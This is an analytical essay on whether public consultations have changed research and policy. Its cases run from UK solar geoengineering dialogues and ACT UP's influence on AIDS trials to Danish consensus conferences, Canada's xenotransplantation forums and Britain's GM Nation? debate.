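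Many participants strongly supported computer modelling. Some also accepted small, carefully controlled outdoor experiments, but many were wary of them. There was little support for large experiments or for using the technology. Participants drew up six principles for research, such as doing no harm, not distracting from emission cuts and sharing control internationally. They disagreed about whether to keep private companies out.

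The participants' clearest preference could not change NERC's programme, which already consisted entirely of modelling. NERC's call for proposals, *Modelling environmental responses to solar radiation management*, had ruled out outdoor research. In July 2025, two months before the first workshop, a minister confirmed that the four projects would involve no outdoor experiments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Geoengineering* (2025). Small outdoor experiments were possible in a separate £56.8 million programme run by another public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Participants heard about ARIA's work, but Hopkins Van Mil acknowledges that they didn't explore outdoor experiments in depth and recommends a separate deliberation on that subject.

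NERC has promised that the principles will inform its approach. In the report's foreword, it says it will develop a research framework with the government, ARIA and the scientists it funds, contribute to international work on governance, and fund research that addresses participants' concerns, including unintended consequences. UKRI's *Public dialogue explores solar radiation modification research* adds that the findings will inform the four current projects as well as future research. These statements don't commit NERC to changing any project, and no funding depends on them.

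Christine Merk, a researcher in Germany who studies public views of the technology, said in SRM360's *UK Public Dialogue Finds Support for SRM Research, With Reservations* that earlier focus groups, citizens' juries and surveys had found much the same as the dialogue. Participants made some suggestions that the scientists could still act on. For example, they wanted the models to reflect today's imbalances of power between countries, to show what the technology would mean for nations with little influence. If the four projects run such scenarios by 2030, that would be better evidence that participants influenced the research than a set of principles most researchers already accept.

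### AIDS patients and the rules of drug trials

American AIDS activists had much more power over research because the researchers depended on them. ACT UP, a protest group founded in New York in 1987, challenged the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the government scientists who ran most AIDS trials. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes this history in *Impure Science* (1996).

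AIDS activists wanted dying patients to get experimental drugs before the usual years of testing were over. They opposed trials that gave very sick patients a placebo, and rules that barred participants from taking other medicines, including drugs to prevent the infections that often killed people with AIDS. They wanted trials to admit more women, people of colour and drug users, and they asked for seats on the committees that designed the trials. In October 1988 more than a thousand people protested outside the FDA's headquarters in Maryland.

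Protest alone might not have changed the trials, but the researchers also needed patients to cooperate. A placebo trial works only if participants take what they are given, take nothing else and stay until the end. Some AIDS patients had their capsules analysed to see whether they were getting the drug. Others shared their pills, took smuggled medicines on the side or dropped out. Trials that patients thought unfair therefore tended to produce unreliable data. This allowed activists to argue for their demands on scientific grounds, and some government statisticians came to agree with them.

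In 1989, patients who could not join the trials of a new AIDS drug called ddI gained access to it while the trials were still running, through an arrangement called the parallel track. The main federal network of AIDS trials began admitting activists to its committees in 1990, and the rules on who could join trials and what other medicines they could take became more flexible. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early indicator, such as a count of immune cells, but requires it to confirm the benefit later.

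Drug companies and the Reagan administration, which favoured lighter regulation, were also pressing the FDA to move more quickly, so the activists deserve only part of the credit for faster access. The changes to trial design and committee membership are easier to attribute to the activists, because companies and deregulators had little reason to ask for patients on committees.

Accelerated approval is still in use and now covers many cancer drugs, but some activists came to doubt part of what they had won. In 1993 a large European trial called Concorde found that starting the drug AZT early raised immune-cell counts but did not help patients live longer, which cast doubt on using those counts as an early sign that a drug works. The following year, members of the Treatment Action Group, an ACT UP offshoot, urged the FDA to require a larger trial before approving another new drug.

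ACT UP did not speak for every patient either. Reynolds, Kennedy and Symons (2022), in *If deliberation is the answer, what is the question?*, note the criticism that relatively powerful white men dominated ACT UP. They also point out that ACT UP wanted the research to succeed. The opponents of SPICE wanted the test stopped, so the team had much less to offer them in negotiation.

### NASA's asteroid forums

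In 2014 NASA was planning to bring asteroid material near the Moon for astronauts to visit, and was choosing between capturing a whole small asteroid and picking a boulder off a larger one. A network of universities and science museums called ECAST held public forums for the agency in Phoenix and Boston, with 186 participants in all. They read background material, discussed the options in small groups and considered how to detect asteroids and protect the Earth from them.

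NASA chose the boulder in March 2015. The organisers reported that the choice was consistent with participants' preferences, and that participants' strong interest in protecting the Earth had influenced the creation of NASA's planetary defence office. NASA also told the organisers that its internal briefings had discussed the range of values participants expressed.

Reynolds and colleagues praise the organisers for publishing this evidence but find it weak. Agreement on the mission is little evidence that the forums influenced NASA, because a coin toss would match the public's preference half the time. NASA also had technical reasons for its choice, since the boulder mission would test more of the techniques it wanted for a journey to Mars. As for the planetary defence office, NASA's own inspector general had criticised the agency's asteroid programme as poorly organised in September 2014,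 before the forums met, and that explains the office at least as well as the forums do.

NASA also seems to have been nervous about public input. Reynolds and colleagues cite a doctoral study whose interviews suggest that the agency limited where it published the forum report online to avoid scrutiny, and that administrators worried about receiving advice that departed from what was already "politically blessed". The forums reached the right people in time, but nobody outside NASA can show that they changed the choice. NASA cancelled the mission in 2017.

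Holding the forums at all was unusual. CSPO's *Workshop Report* (2023) links successful projects of this kind to staff inside an agency who champion them and know how to get past the regulations. It also lists three federal ECAST projects that began in 2016 and never reached a public forum. The Department of Energy's five forums on nuclear waste were cancelled, and projects on genetically modified algae and on mice with gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a population, involved only stakeholders.

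### Social scientists in the laboratory

In midstream modulation, a social scientist or philosopher tries to influence research from inside the laboratory by working alongside the researchers and regularly asking what they are deciding, what else they could do and whom the choice might affect. Erik Fisher, who developed the method with the engineer Roop Mahajan and the philosopher Carl Mitcham, tried it in Mahajan's laboratory at the University of Colorado. Fisher reported that after these conversations a graduate student making carbon nanotubes tried a different catalyst, partly for safety reasons.

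A visiting scholar's involvement is only a borderline case of public participation, since no member of the public takes part and the scholar decides which outside concerns to raise. It reaches decisions that no panel would hear about, but those decisions are small, and the person reporting the change was also trying to bring it about. The Colmar vineyard committee is a stronger example of changing research in progress, because local people sat on it and the whole trial was redesigned.

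### Can engagement stall research?

Reynolds and colleagues raise a more general objection to public engagement. They argue that calls for wide and early engagement have blocked field research on solar geoengineering without anyone having to show that the research was bad. They say that every delay means lost knowledge, which evaluations tend to ignore, and that the people who demand engagement should have to show that it works. They also worry that, because engagement happens mostly in rich countries, it may favour rich people's fears over the needs of people more exposed to climate change. Survey evidence gives this some support. A study of more than 30,000 people in 30 countries, described by SRM360, found more support for climate-intervention technologies in the Global South than in the Global North.

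Their main example is SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment that would have released a small amount of material from a balloon in the stratosphere and measured what it did. Its planners expected it to affect the climate less than a single airliner flight would. Its advisory committee wanted input from members of the public around the world. In 2021 the team called off an equipment test in Sweden after the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected. The test would not have released any material. In 2024 Harvard announced the end of the experiment. Frank Keutsch, its lead scientist, said it was time to focus on other research, according to Scientific American.

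The objection is strongest when the requirement to consult has no end. A team can consult the people who live near an airfield, but if it must consult the whole world it can never finish, and anyone who wants to stop the research can always ask for more consultation.

Stilgoe (2015) replies in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* that scientists need a social licence to experiment, and that the public can reasonably ask about an experiment's purpose as well as its physical risks. SPICE did face criticism on its merits, some of it from scientists. David Keith, a leading geoengineering researcher who helped lead SCoPEx, called the balloon test misguided because cost was the one problem that spraying the stratosphere didn't have. The participant who objected to building a delivery system before knowing whether the technique worked had made a similar point.

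Leaving the public out doesn't reliably protect research either. Stilgoe recalls that French scientists carried out thousands of field trials of GM crops in the decade to 1996 with little public attention. Over the next ten years activists targeted the trials and destroyed crops. In 2024 researchers working on brightening clouds began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. They had told the city little about the spraying, and the city council stopped it.

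In *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (Legal Planet, 2024), the adviser asked whether geoengineering experiments would go ahead without a predictable, shared process for governing them, and whether researchers would become even more reluctant to engage with the public. SPICE had part of such a process, with five written conditions and a named panel, but the team did not know when it would get an answer. A deadline would have addressed much of Hunt's complaint. It would not have satisfied campaigners who rejected geoengineering altogether, and no amount of consultation was likely to do so.

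## Deliberation before a law is written: consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies

A parliament usually knows some months ahead which subjects it will debate, so people who want to influence a law have a clearer deadline than the SPICE team had. In the 1980s Denmark designed the consensus conference to fit that timetable, and organisers in at least sixteen other countries copied it. Other governments have used larger assemblies and national consultations at the same stage.

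### How a Danish consensus conference worked

The Danish parliament created the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 to advise it and encourage public debate. The state funded the Board but did not direct its work. The Board's best-known method, the consensus conference, had an American origin, as Guston recounts in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (1998). In 1977 the US National Institutes of Health began bringing medical experts together to settle disputes, starting with one over breast cancer screening. The Danes kept the panel that hears evidence and writes a joint statement, but they put lay people on it.

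The Board could set up a conference on a contested technology several months before parliament was due to deal with it. According to *Consensus Conferences*, an encyclopedia entry, members of parliament could ask for one, and the lead time helped the panel's views reach them before the debate. Parliament seldom made such requests. Heierbacher, in *The Danish Board of Technology*, describes an annual call for ideas that drew well over a hundred suggestions, from which the Board chose six or seven projects. One or two of these became consensus conferences.

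The Board wanted subjects of moderate breadth, according to Sclove's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010). The toxicity of a single chemical was too narrow, and a national environmental strategy was too broad. The Board then appointed a small steering committee, which might include an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public interest group. The committee checked the background paper that the panel would read.

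To recruit the panel, the Board advertised in newspapers or wrote to as many as 2,000 people chosen at random. Anyone interested sent a one-page letter about themselves and their reasons for applying. From the 100 to 200 replies, the Board picked about 15 people of different ages, occupations and regions who had no special knowledge of the subject or stake in it. The panel was not a random sample, since everyone on it had volunteered.

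The panel met for two preparatory weekends. On the first, members discussed the background paper and began writing their own questions. The Board used these to find suitable experts, including representatives of industry, unions and environmental groups. On the second weekend the panel refined its questions, and the Board then asked the experts to prepare short answers in plain language.

The conference itself lasted three or four days and was open to the public. Sclove describes a four-day version held in the parliament building. On the first day, each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions. On the second day, the panel cross-examined all the experts together, then sent them away and started writing. Members worked through the third day on a report of 15 to 30 pages, which recorded what they agreed on and any remaining differences. On the last day, the experts could correct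 factual errors but not comment on the panel's opinions. The panel presented the report at a press conference, and the Board sent it to members of parliament.

The joint cross-examination matters because lay people cannot check technical claims themselves but can notice when specialists contradict each other. Blok calls these events "expert dissent conferences" for this reason in *Experts on public trial* (2007), a study of a 2003 conference on environmental economics. The organisers still had considerable influence, because panel members chose their experts from a list the planning committee had drawn up.

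### What the Danish parliament did

The first conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament afterwards left animal gene technology out of the government's first biotechnology research programme. The timing was good because the technology was at an early stage and the programme was new.

Parliament was already wary of the technology, however. *Denmark* (Toft, 1996) describes a heated public debate in the mid-1980s that led to a 1986 law virtually banning the release of genetically modified organisms. The panel was therefore advising legislators who were inclined to agree with it. The conference is still a plausible reason for parliament's decision to withhold money from research on animals, because the ban on releases did not require that decision.

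The 1989 conference was on food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs and pests in food. Parliament then decided against irradiation for everything except dry spices. This is the clearest Danish case, because the question was specific and parliament kept to the policy in the following years. Accounts differ on what the panel asked for. The Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology* describes its advice as a recommendation against government funding, which parliament endorsed, while Sclove describes a prohibition on the practice. Neither account explains what members of parliament had intended to do before the conference, so the case is better evidence that parliament adopted the panel's advice than that the advice changed its decision.

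The Board's favourite example is a conference on mapping the human genome, also held in 1989. In the description reproduced in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*, the Board links its conferences to a ban on genetic testing for employment and insurance. Heierbacher describes a 1992 ban on requiring blood tests from job applicants, which seems to be the same reform, and attributes it only partly to a conference.

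These three conferences appear in almost every account of Danish success, and all took place by 1989. The Board lists 22 conferences up to 2002, on subjects including fishing, road pricing and electronic surveillance. The early ones may have had more influence because Denmark was writing its first rules on biotechnology at the time. Advocates may also keep repeating the few good examples. Sclove, one of these advocates, helped bring the format to the United States.

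Some effects came outside parliament. In 1992 a panel on genetically engineered animals objected to designing animals to withstand the harsh conditions of industrial farming, but supported genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. According to Sclove, the Danish biotechnology company Novo Nordisk re-evaluated its research strategy after a conference report that took this position. He doesn't say which projects the company changed.

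### Asking the legislators

In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) studied whether the conferences influenced their intended audiences. He surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and used a representative opinion poll to find out whether the public had heard of the conferences. According to Guston, the study covered thirteen conferences.

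Heierbacher gives figures from "a recent European study", very probably this one. Three quarters of the members of parliament knew about consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. But only 13% of those who knew about them, or about 10% of all members, thought that they sometimes led to parliamentary discussions, debates or initiatives such as laws and guidelines.

The attendance figure is remarkable because no other exercise described so far drew more than a third of a national legislature. The 13% is harder to interpret. Members elected in the 1990s would not have seen what happened after the conferences of 1987 and 1989, and a politician may not remember where an argument came from. Still, if the conferences had regularly changed laws, more members would probably have noticed. The Open University's statement that the conferences had "unequivocal effects on policy making"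 is true of a few cases at most.

Timing was part of the problem, even though the Board planned around parliament's calendar. Heierbacher writes that the Board's reports often seemed to come too early or too late, sometimes years before parliament considered an issue and sometimes a few months after it had decided. Members of parliament also seldom came to the meetings the Board arranged to present its results.

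Joss's interviews gave a more favorable picture than the survey. Sclove recounts that members generally appreciated the conferences, and that several eagerly took reports down from their office shelves. Joss concluded that participation should help elected institutions assess technology but not replace them, and that it is more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate, as it was in Denmark. The Board also paid for more than 600 local debates on biotechnology in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so a panel's report reached politicians whose constituents were discussing the same subject.

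A European Commission study in 1991 found that Danes understood and supported their national biotechnology policy more than other Europeans did theirs, and Sclove credits the conferences and local debates. But Danish policy was also unusually restrictive, and people who were worried about the technology may have supported the policy for that reason.

Some of the Board's results outlasted it. According to Participedia, the Danish government dissolved the Board in 2011 and a private foundation took over its work. The foundation still uses consensus conferences.

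### Copies without a decision behind them

Organisers abroad found it easier to copy the panel, the weekends and the cross-examination than the connection to a parliament. In *Between Consensus and Citizens*, Marris and Joly (1999) counted 19 consensus conferences outside Denmark by the end of 1999, ten of them on genetic modification in food and farming. Most of those ten took place after 1996, when GM crops first reached the world market on a large scale. Marris and Joly conclude that governments had used the format to get out of a controversy, whereas its Danish inventors had meant it to help people judge a technology before developers settled its form.

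Britain held its 1994 conference on plant biotechnology while most questions about GM food were still open there, including what shops could sell and how they should label it. The United States had approved the first genetically engineered tomato for sale only a few weeks before the panel began its preparation (Durant 1994, *Taking tomatoes seriously*). More than 400 people applied for the 16 places on the panel, which included a road sweeper, an airline pilot and a retired engineer, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*.

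The British panel had no pending decision to advise on. An expert committee already controlled the release of GM organisms, and the government had no pressing need to change its policy. The organisers chose the subject mainly because they wanted to try the method. Times Higher Education reported that November that the head of the research council that paid for the conference had promised to take its findings into account in funding discussions. The Open University nevertheless judges the influence on policy negligible. It adds that the recommendations were not especially innovative, partly because a panel that must reach consensus is unlikely to agree on anything radical.

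The American version, held in April 1997, was about telecommunications and the future of democracy. Sclove's Loka Institute, Tufts University and several other organisations ran it near Boston for about $64,000. Students telephoned about a thousand randomly selected numbers to find candidates, and the organisers found more through posters and community groups. They paid each of the 15 panellists $100 a day. The panel called for privacy protection on the internet, compulsory community involvement in telecommunications policy, and a share of high-tech companies' earnings for communities and non-profit organisations.

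Seven to nine months later, Guston, a political scientist at Rutgers University, had his graduate students interview 37 people connected with the panel, including all but one of the panellists and all but two of the experts. Nobody could name a law, budget or regulation that the panel had changed, and respondents agreed on this more than on any other point.

Congress had already made the main choices in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which deregulated much of the industry and promised everyone access to services at affordable rates. Federal regulators were still working out the details of that promise, which was partly why the organisers had picked telecommunications. The panellists heard about the upcoming issues but chose broader questions, so their statement was too general for officials to use. The organisers invited Vice President Al Gore and the head of the federal telecommunications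 agency, but neither took part. The staff of a sympathetic congressman found the report untimely.

Several organisers said they had never expected to change policy and only wanted to see whether the format would work in the United States. They got good evidence that it would. In PLA Notes (2001), Sclove reported that all 15 panellists, including six who had never used the internet, attended every session. But he also admitted that the panel heard three similar, upbeat presentations on computers in schools and none from a critic. The organisers could not afford to keep the experts for a second day, so the panel could not question them together.

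The panel made a few officials more interested in public participation. One organiser briefed three federal agencies about the format, and the White House science office looked into holding a panel on the environment. Guston did not find that any of these contacts led to another panel.

### France: a panel after the announcement

The French conference on GM food in June 1998 should have been in a stronger position because the government itself had asked for it. France had sponsored the European application for an insect-resistant maize made by the company that became Novartis. In February 1997, after the European Commission approved the maize, the French government allowed people to import, sell and eat it but not to grow it in France, which almost everyone thought made no sense.

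A new coalition of the left and the Greens took office that summer. In November it authorised farmers to grow the maize, and in the same press release it announced a public debate in the form of a Danish consensus conference. Until the debate ended, it would approve no GM plants other than maize. Campaigners complained that ministers were consulting people about a decision they had already made, and industry representatives privately had doubts about the timing too.

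Some decisions were still open, such as whether to allow GM oilseed rape and sugar beet, how to label food, and who should sit on the expert committee. But ministers had already announced their preferences on much of this, including precise labelling, monitoring of GM maize in the fields, and an expert committee more open to consumer and environmental groups. The government also needed time, because the European Commission and the United States were pressing France to accept more GM imports, and the conference gave it a respectable reason to wait.

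The government handed the conference to the French parliament's technology assessment office, which put Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a Socialist deputy, in charge. The office insisted on independence from ministers, which protected the process but weakened the link between the panel and the people who would decide. The office appointed no interest groups to the steering committee, and a marketing agency recruited the panel. Organisers allowed six months for a process that the Danish Board thought needed about twelve, so the conference fell in the middle of the football World Cup.

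The panel questioned 27 experts and wrote its report in a single 20-hour session. Observers summed up the report as "yes, but". The panel accepted GM crops if the government ensured reliable labelling, kept GM and ordinary food separate along the whole supply chain, included public representatives in the regulatory system, passed laws on liability for later harm, and expanded public research on ecological risks. It also wanted developers to stop using antibiotic-resistance genes as markers in GM plants. Some members wanted a moratorium until the government met these conditions.

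On 30 July the government approved two more types of GM maize and imposed a two-year moratorium on plants such as oilseed rape, which can cross with wild relatives. It promised labelling and a system for tracing GM food. Marris and Joly found these positions essentially the same as the government's positions in November. The government kept its own view where it disagreed with the panel, and decided to judge plants with antibiotic-resistance genes case by case. Only one of the panel's recommendations, on liability, concerned what had been a minor issue in the earlier French debate, and Marris and Joly do not list liability among the July decisions.

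Senior civil servants told Marris and Joly that the panel had backed up the government's position. Marris and Joly agree that the conference consolidated a policy already taking shape, but think this mattered because not everyone in government had accepted that policy. The months of waiting also gave supermarkets, research institutes and new campaign groups time to take positions. In June 1999 France successfully pressed for the European Union to suspend further approvals of GM crops and foods. This went beyond the policy of July 1998, but by then protests and food companies' reluctance to sell GM products were also pushing the government in that direction, so the panel's influence on the decision is impossible to isolate.

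Less changed at home. By the time Marris and Joly wrote, the government had commissioned studies of how to trace GM food but had no working tracing system. It had put substantial new money into research on the effects of GM crops, including social and economic effects, and had also gone ahead with a large public-private programme in plant biotechnology.

### Canada: whether to start at all

Xenotransplantation means transplanting animal cells, tissues or organs into people. In the 1990s it seemed a promising answer to the shortage of human organs, and researchers worked mainly with pigs. Then virologists began to worry that pig viruses could infect patients and spread. Some scientists called for a moratorium until society had debated the risk.

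Canada was in a good position to hold that debate. Researchers there were experimenting on animals, but no one had started a trial with patients, so every option from permission to a permanent ban was still open. The health ministry, Health Canada, could have received an application for a trial at any time. Officials had published a proposed safety standard in 1999, which suggests that they were preparing to regulate trials rather than prohibit them. Health Canada then paid the Canadian Public Health Association, an independent body, to ask the public whether the country should proceed and on what conditions.

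The Canadian Public Health Association's *Animal-to-human transplantation* (2001) gives the results of a public consultation on the subject. The association appointed a Public Advisory Group, which organised six citizen forums, from Halifax to Yellowknife, with 107 panellists in all. Panellists received written material, then spent two and a half days questioning experts and a transplant recipient and discussing the issue. The group also commissioned a telephone survey of 1,519 people, most of whom knew little about the subject.

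| Should Canada proceed? | Telephone survey | Forum panellists at the start | Forum panellists at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, including yes with conditions | 65% | 55% | 46% |
| No, including not at present | 24% | 27% | 53% |
| Unsure or no answer | 11% | 18% | 1% |

The panellists became more certain and more cautious. By the end, 46% said yes, all with conditions such as strict and open regulation, and 53% said no. About a third of those who said no meant "not now, but possibly in the future". The advisory group recommended that Canada not proceed with human trials "at this time", while research on animals continued and the government developed legislation. This was a fair reading of a divided result, since only 34% of the panel was opposed for good, too few to justify a permanent ban.

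*Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion* (Cheng, 2015) reports that the government never passed a ban, but that a de facto moratorium followed. Health Canada (2010) stated in a notice that it had approved no xenotransplantation trials. The moratorium had therefore lasted about nine years by then, even though companies could still legally apply.

It's less clear that the forums caused this. Several European countries adopted similar pauses, and Australia imposed a five-year moratorium after a more conventional national inquiry. The danger of a new epidemic gave any health ministry a strong reason to wait. Canada might well have been cautious without the 107 panellists, although their advice made caution easier to defend and gave officials a public record that anyone proposing a trial would have to answer. *Institutional policy learning and public consultation* (Jones and Einsiedel,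 2011) reports that participants in the research linked the consultation to a wider shift towards openness in policymaking.

### Britain: permission for mitochondrial donation

Britain made the opposite decision about a different reproductive technology, mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria are small structures that supply cells with energy, and they carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in those genes can cause severe disease. To avoid passing them on, doctors transfer the parents' main genetic material into an egg or embryo from a donor with healthy mitochondria. The child has a very small amount of the donor's DNA, which a daughter can pass on to her own children.

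In 2012 British clinics could not legally offer this as a treatment. But Parliament had amended its fertility law in 2008 so that ministers could later permit it through regulations, without a new act. The two Houses can accept or reject such regulations but cannot rewrite them. The main choices left were whether to use the power, when, and with what safeguards. Ministers had not formally decided, but an established British research team was asking for permission.

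Ministers asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, to find out what the public thought. In 2012 the HFEA held deliberative workshops and public meetings, commissioned a representative survey, spoke to patients and invited anyone to fill in a questionnaire. In March 2013 it advised ministers that there was general support for the treatment, provided it was safe enough and regulated.

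Most people who answered the open questionnaire were against it. Critics of the decision have pointed to this, and the HFEA replies that the respondents selected themselves. The Canadian advisory group had seen the same pattern, with only 26% of website respondents in favour of proceeding, and it also gave more weight to its forums. It is reasonable to give more weight to people who were chosen for balance and have studied the question. It is safer if organisers announce this rule before they see the answers, because otherwise a commissioning body can favour whichever group agrees with it.

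The government announced in June 2013 that it would draft regulations. It consulted again on the draft in 2014 and waited for a further scientific review of safety. In February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48. The HFEA gave a clinic in Newcastle the first licence in 2017, and in July 2025 doctors there reported the births of eight babies.

The public's advice matched what ministers were already inclined to do, so the consultation probably did not change the decision to permit the treatment. It may have sped up the decision, since members of Parliament could cite evidence of public support against religious and ethical objections. Opposition in the workshops and the survey would have been a better test of the consultation's influence. Ministers would have found it hard to ignore because they had to win a free vote in both Houses.

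### France again: 150 citizens and the 5G auction

The Citizens' Convention on Climate had a stronger promise behind it than any Danish panel. President Emmanuel Macron set it up after the yellow vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Its members, chosen by lot, met between October 2019 and June 2020 to propose ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

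One of the 149 proposals was a moratorium on 5G, the new generation of mobile networks, until the authorities had assessed its effects on health and the climate. When Macron met the members on 29 June 2020, he accepted 146 of the proposals, including the moratorium.

The government could still have stopped 5G, since it had not yet sold the radio frequencies that operators needed. But the telecommunications regulator had opened the sale at the end of 2019, and the pandemic had delayed an auction planned for that spring. The government wanted 5G for French industry and expected at least €2 billion from the sale. In September about 70 left-wing and Green politicians, including the mayors of several large cities, called for a moratorium. Macron answered that France would go ahead, and mocked opponents as preferring the "Amish model". The auction began on 29 September and raised about €2.8 billion.

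The French health and safety agency published its main assessment in April 2021, months after operators had switched on their networks, and found new health risks unlikely. The finding supports the government's judgement on health, but it doesn't address the members' argument that the state should assess the technology before selling the right to build it.

The convention also asked the government to end domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours. The government received this proposal before it had drafted its climate bill, and the proposal fared better than the moratorium. In 2021 parliament banned such flights where the train took less than two and a half hours. This would count as partial uptake, but ministers had already chosen the two-and-a-half-hour limit in the spring of 2020, before the convention delivered its report, when they made it a condition of rescue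 loans for Air France.

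## A late national debate: whether to allow GM crops in Britain

Britain held its national debate on GM crops in the summer of 2003, when companies had finished developing the first crops and needed only permission to sell the seed. By then, supermarkets, campaigners and European law had limited what the government could decide.

When a GM tomato paste went on sale in Britain in 1996, shops reported good sales. Howarth (2012), in *Discursive intersections of newspapers and policy elites*, traces how this changed from mid-1998, after Prince Charles criticised the technology and the scientist Árpád Pusztai questioned the safety of GM potatoes. Within six months newspapers had launched four campaigns against GM food. Sales collapsed, and well-known high street chains stopped selling it. Ministers feared the row would damage the rest of their technology policy, so they negotiated a five-year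 voluntary moratorium with the biotechnology industry. Most of this pressure was uninvited participation, of the kind Levidow (2022) describes in European farm biotechnology.

The government was also waiting for the results of a large experiment. Many GM crops tolerate a particular weedkiller, so farmers can spray a whole field without killing the crop. In 1998 English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, warned that such spraying could harm farmland wildlife, and the government began trials on working farms to find out. Campaigners tried to destroy some of the trial crops, and police made arrests, but by summer 2003 the trials were nearly finished.

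European law left ministers little room to refuse a crop because people disliked it. EU member states decided together, one crop at a time, after assessing the risks to health and the environment. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, told the Commons in February 2004 that member states had licensed three types of GM maize in 1997 and 1998 (Hansard, 2004). Farmers still couldn't grow them, because no variety was on the British or European seed list.

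### Six weeks of meetings

The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an advisory body with members from different sides of the argument, proposed the debate. In 2001 it urged the government to hold an open process to decide whether farmers should be able to grow the crops being trialled, and to include broader questions about farming. Beckett agreed the following year. She also commissioned a review of the science and a study of the costs and benefits, which ran alongside the debate.

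*GM Nation?* ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* puts its budget at £500,000, which many people thought was too small, though the government disagreed. The budget did not cover an evaluation, so a team of academics offered to do one unpaid. In *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) describe what they saw from the inside.

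The organisers tried to let lay people set the agenda. In November 2002 they held nine workshops, eight of them with people who had taken no active part in the GM controversy, and used the results to prepare the material for the main debate. In June 2003 they held six large public meetings, which drew about 1,000 people. Local authorities and other large organisations hosted about 40 more, and voluntary groups ran over 600 of their own. In all, about 20,000 people attended. The organisers also collected 36,553 feedback forms, roughly half on paper and half through the website.

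Anyone could come to the public meetings, so the organisers recruited 77 people for ten small discussion groups as a check on them. These "narrow-but-deep" groups broadly reflected the population and excluded people already involved in the issue. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. In between, members read about GM, talked to people they knew and kept diaries.

The debate was badly timed as well as short. Scientists published the first results of the farm trials in October, three months after the last meeting, so participants discussed whether to grow these crops without the evidence that ministers would later use to decide.

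### How much opposition there was

The organisers concluded that people were generally uneasy about GM and that few supported growing the crops commercially soon. Many more participants were cautious, suspicious or hostile than supportive, and distrust of both the government and multinational companies was widespread. Just over half of those in the open part of the debate wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances.

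To check these findings, the evaluators commissioned the polling company MORI to put the organisers' questions to a representative sample straight after the debate. According to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), 36% opposed GM food and 13% supported it. Another 39% were undecided, according to a press report reproduced in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*. But 85% thought not enough was known about the long-term effects on health, and 79% wanted regulators separate from government. More than half thought GM crops could help people in developing countries.

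The evaluators concluded that the debate had captured the public's worries well but had probably overstated outright opposition. The main reason is that people with strong views are more likely to attend a meeting or fill in a form. For example, if 36% of the public are opponents, and opponents are twice as likely as everyone else to take part, they make up just over half of the participants. One Conservative spokesman told the Commons that the debate had shown 90% of the public to be against commercial growing. With the same 36%, self-selection could produce that figure if opponents were sixteen times as likely to take part, which is quite possible when fewer than one adult in a thousand returned a form.

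The small groups' responses suggest that self-selection does not fully explain the hostility at the open meetings. Group members began with more doubts and fewer fixed positions than people at the meetings, and they wanted to delay GM crops rather than abandon them. Over the two weeks they became more convinced of some medical benefits and more worried about the risks. Some of the hostility at the meetings may therefore have come from knowing more about the subject, which a telephone or doorstep survey would not detect. The groups had only 77 members, too few to show how much of it did. Ministers could reasonably conclude that most people were cautious and that a large minority were opposed, but not that the country had rejected the technology.

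### The decision of March 2004

In January 2004 the government's scientific advisers, the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), concluded that growing GM beet and oilseed rape as farmers had in the trials would harm arable weeds, which farmland wildlife depends on (Times Higher Education, *UK government advisors identify adverse environmental effects in GM crop trial*, 2004). Beckett announced the government's decision on 9 March (Hansard, 2004).

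| Crop | Evidence from the trials | Government's decision | In line with the debate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | Harm to farmland wildlife | Oppose commercial growing anywhere in the EU under the methods tested | Yes |
| Spring-sown oilseed rape | Harm to farmland wildlife | Oppose, on the same terms | Yes |
| Winter-sown oilseed rape | Results not yet published | None yet | Not applicable |
| Forage maize (cattle feed) | Better for wildlife than the conventional maize it was compared with | Agree in principle, with conditions | Only in its caution |

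The maize decision was the controversial one. The conventional maize in the trials had mostly been treated with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was phasing out, so critics said almost any weedkiller would have seemed less harmful by comparison. The Commons Environmental Audit Committee unanimously recommended against approval. Beckett replied that a separate group of scientists had examined the problem and found the result still held. She required farmers to manage the maize as in the trials, or in ways that did no more harm, and required the maize's owner to supply new evidence if it wanted to renew the EU licence in 2006.

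MPs from several parties asked why the government had held a debate if it was going to ignore the answer. Beckett said that the commission had never intended a referendum (Swiss voters used one in 2005 to impose a moratorium on GM crops). She argued that the debate had shown that people wanted caution, strong regulation and clear labelling, and that the government was providing all three. She acknowledged that the debate had found little support for early commercial growing, but she approved the maize in principle. However, according to *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006), the government had pledged to take lay views into account, along with expert advice, when it decided on commercial growing.

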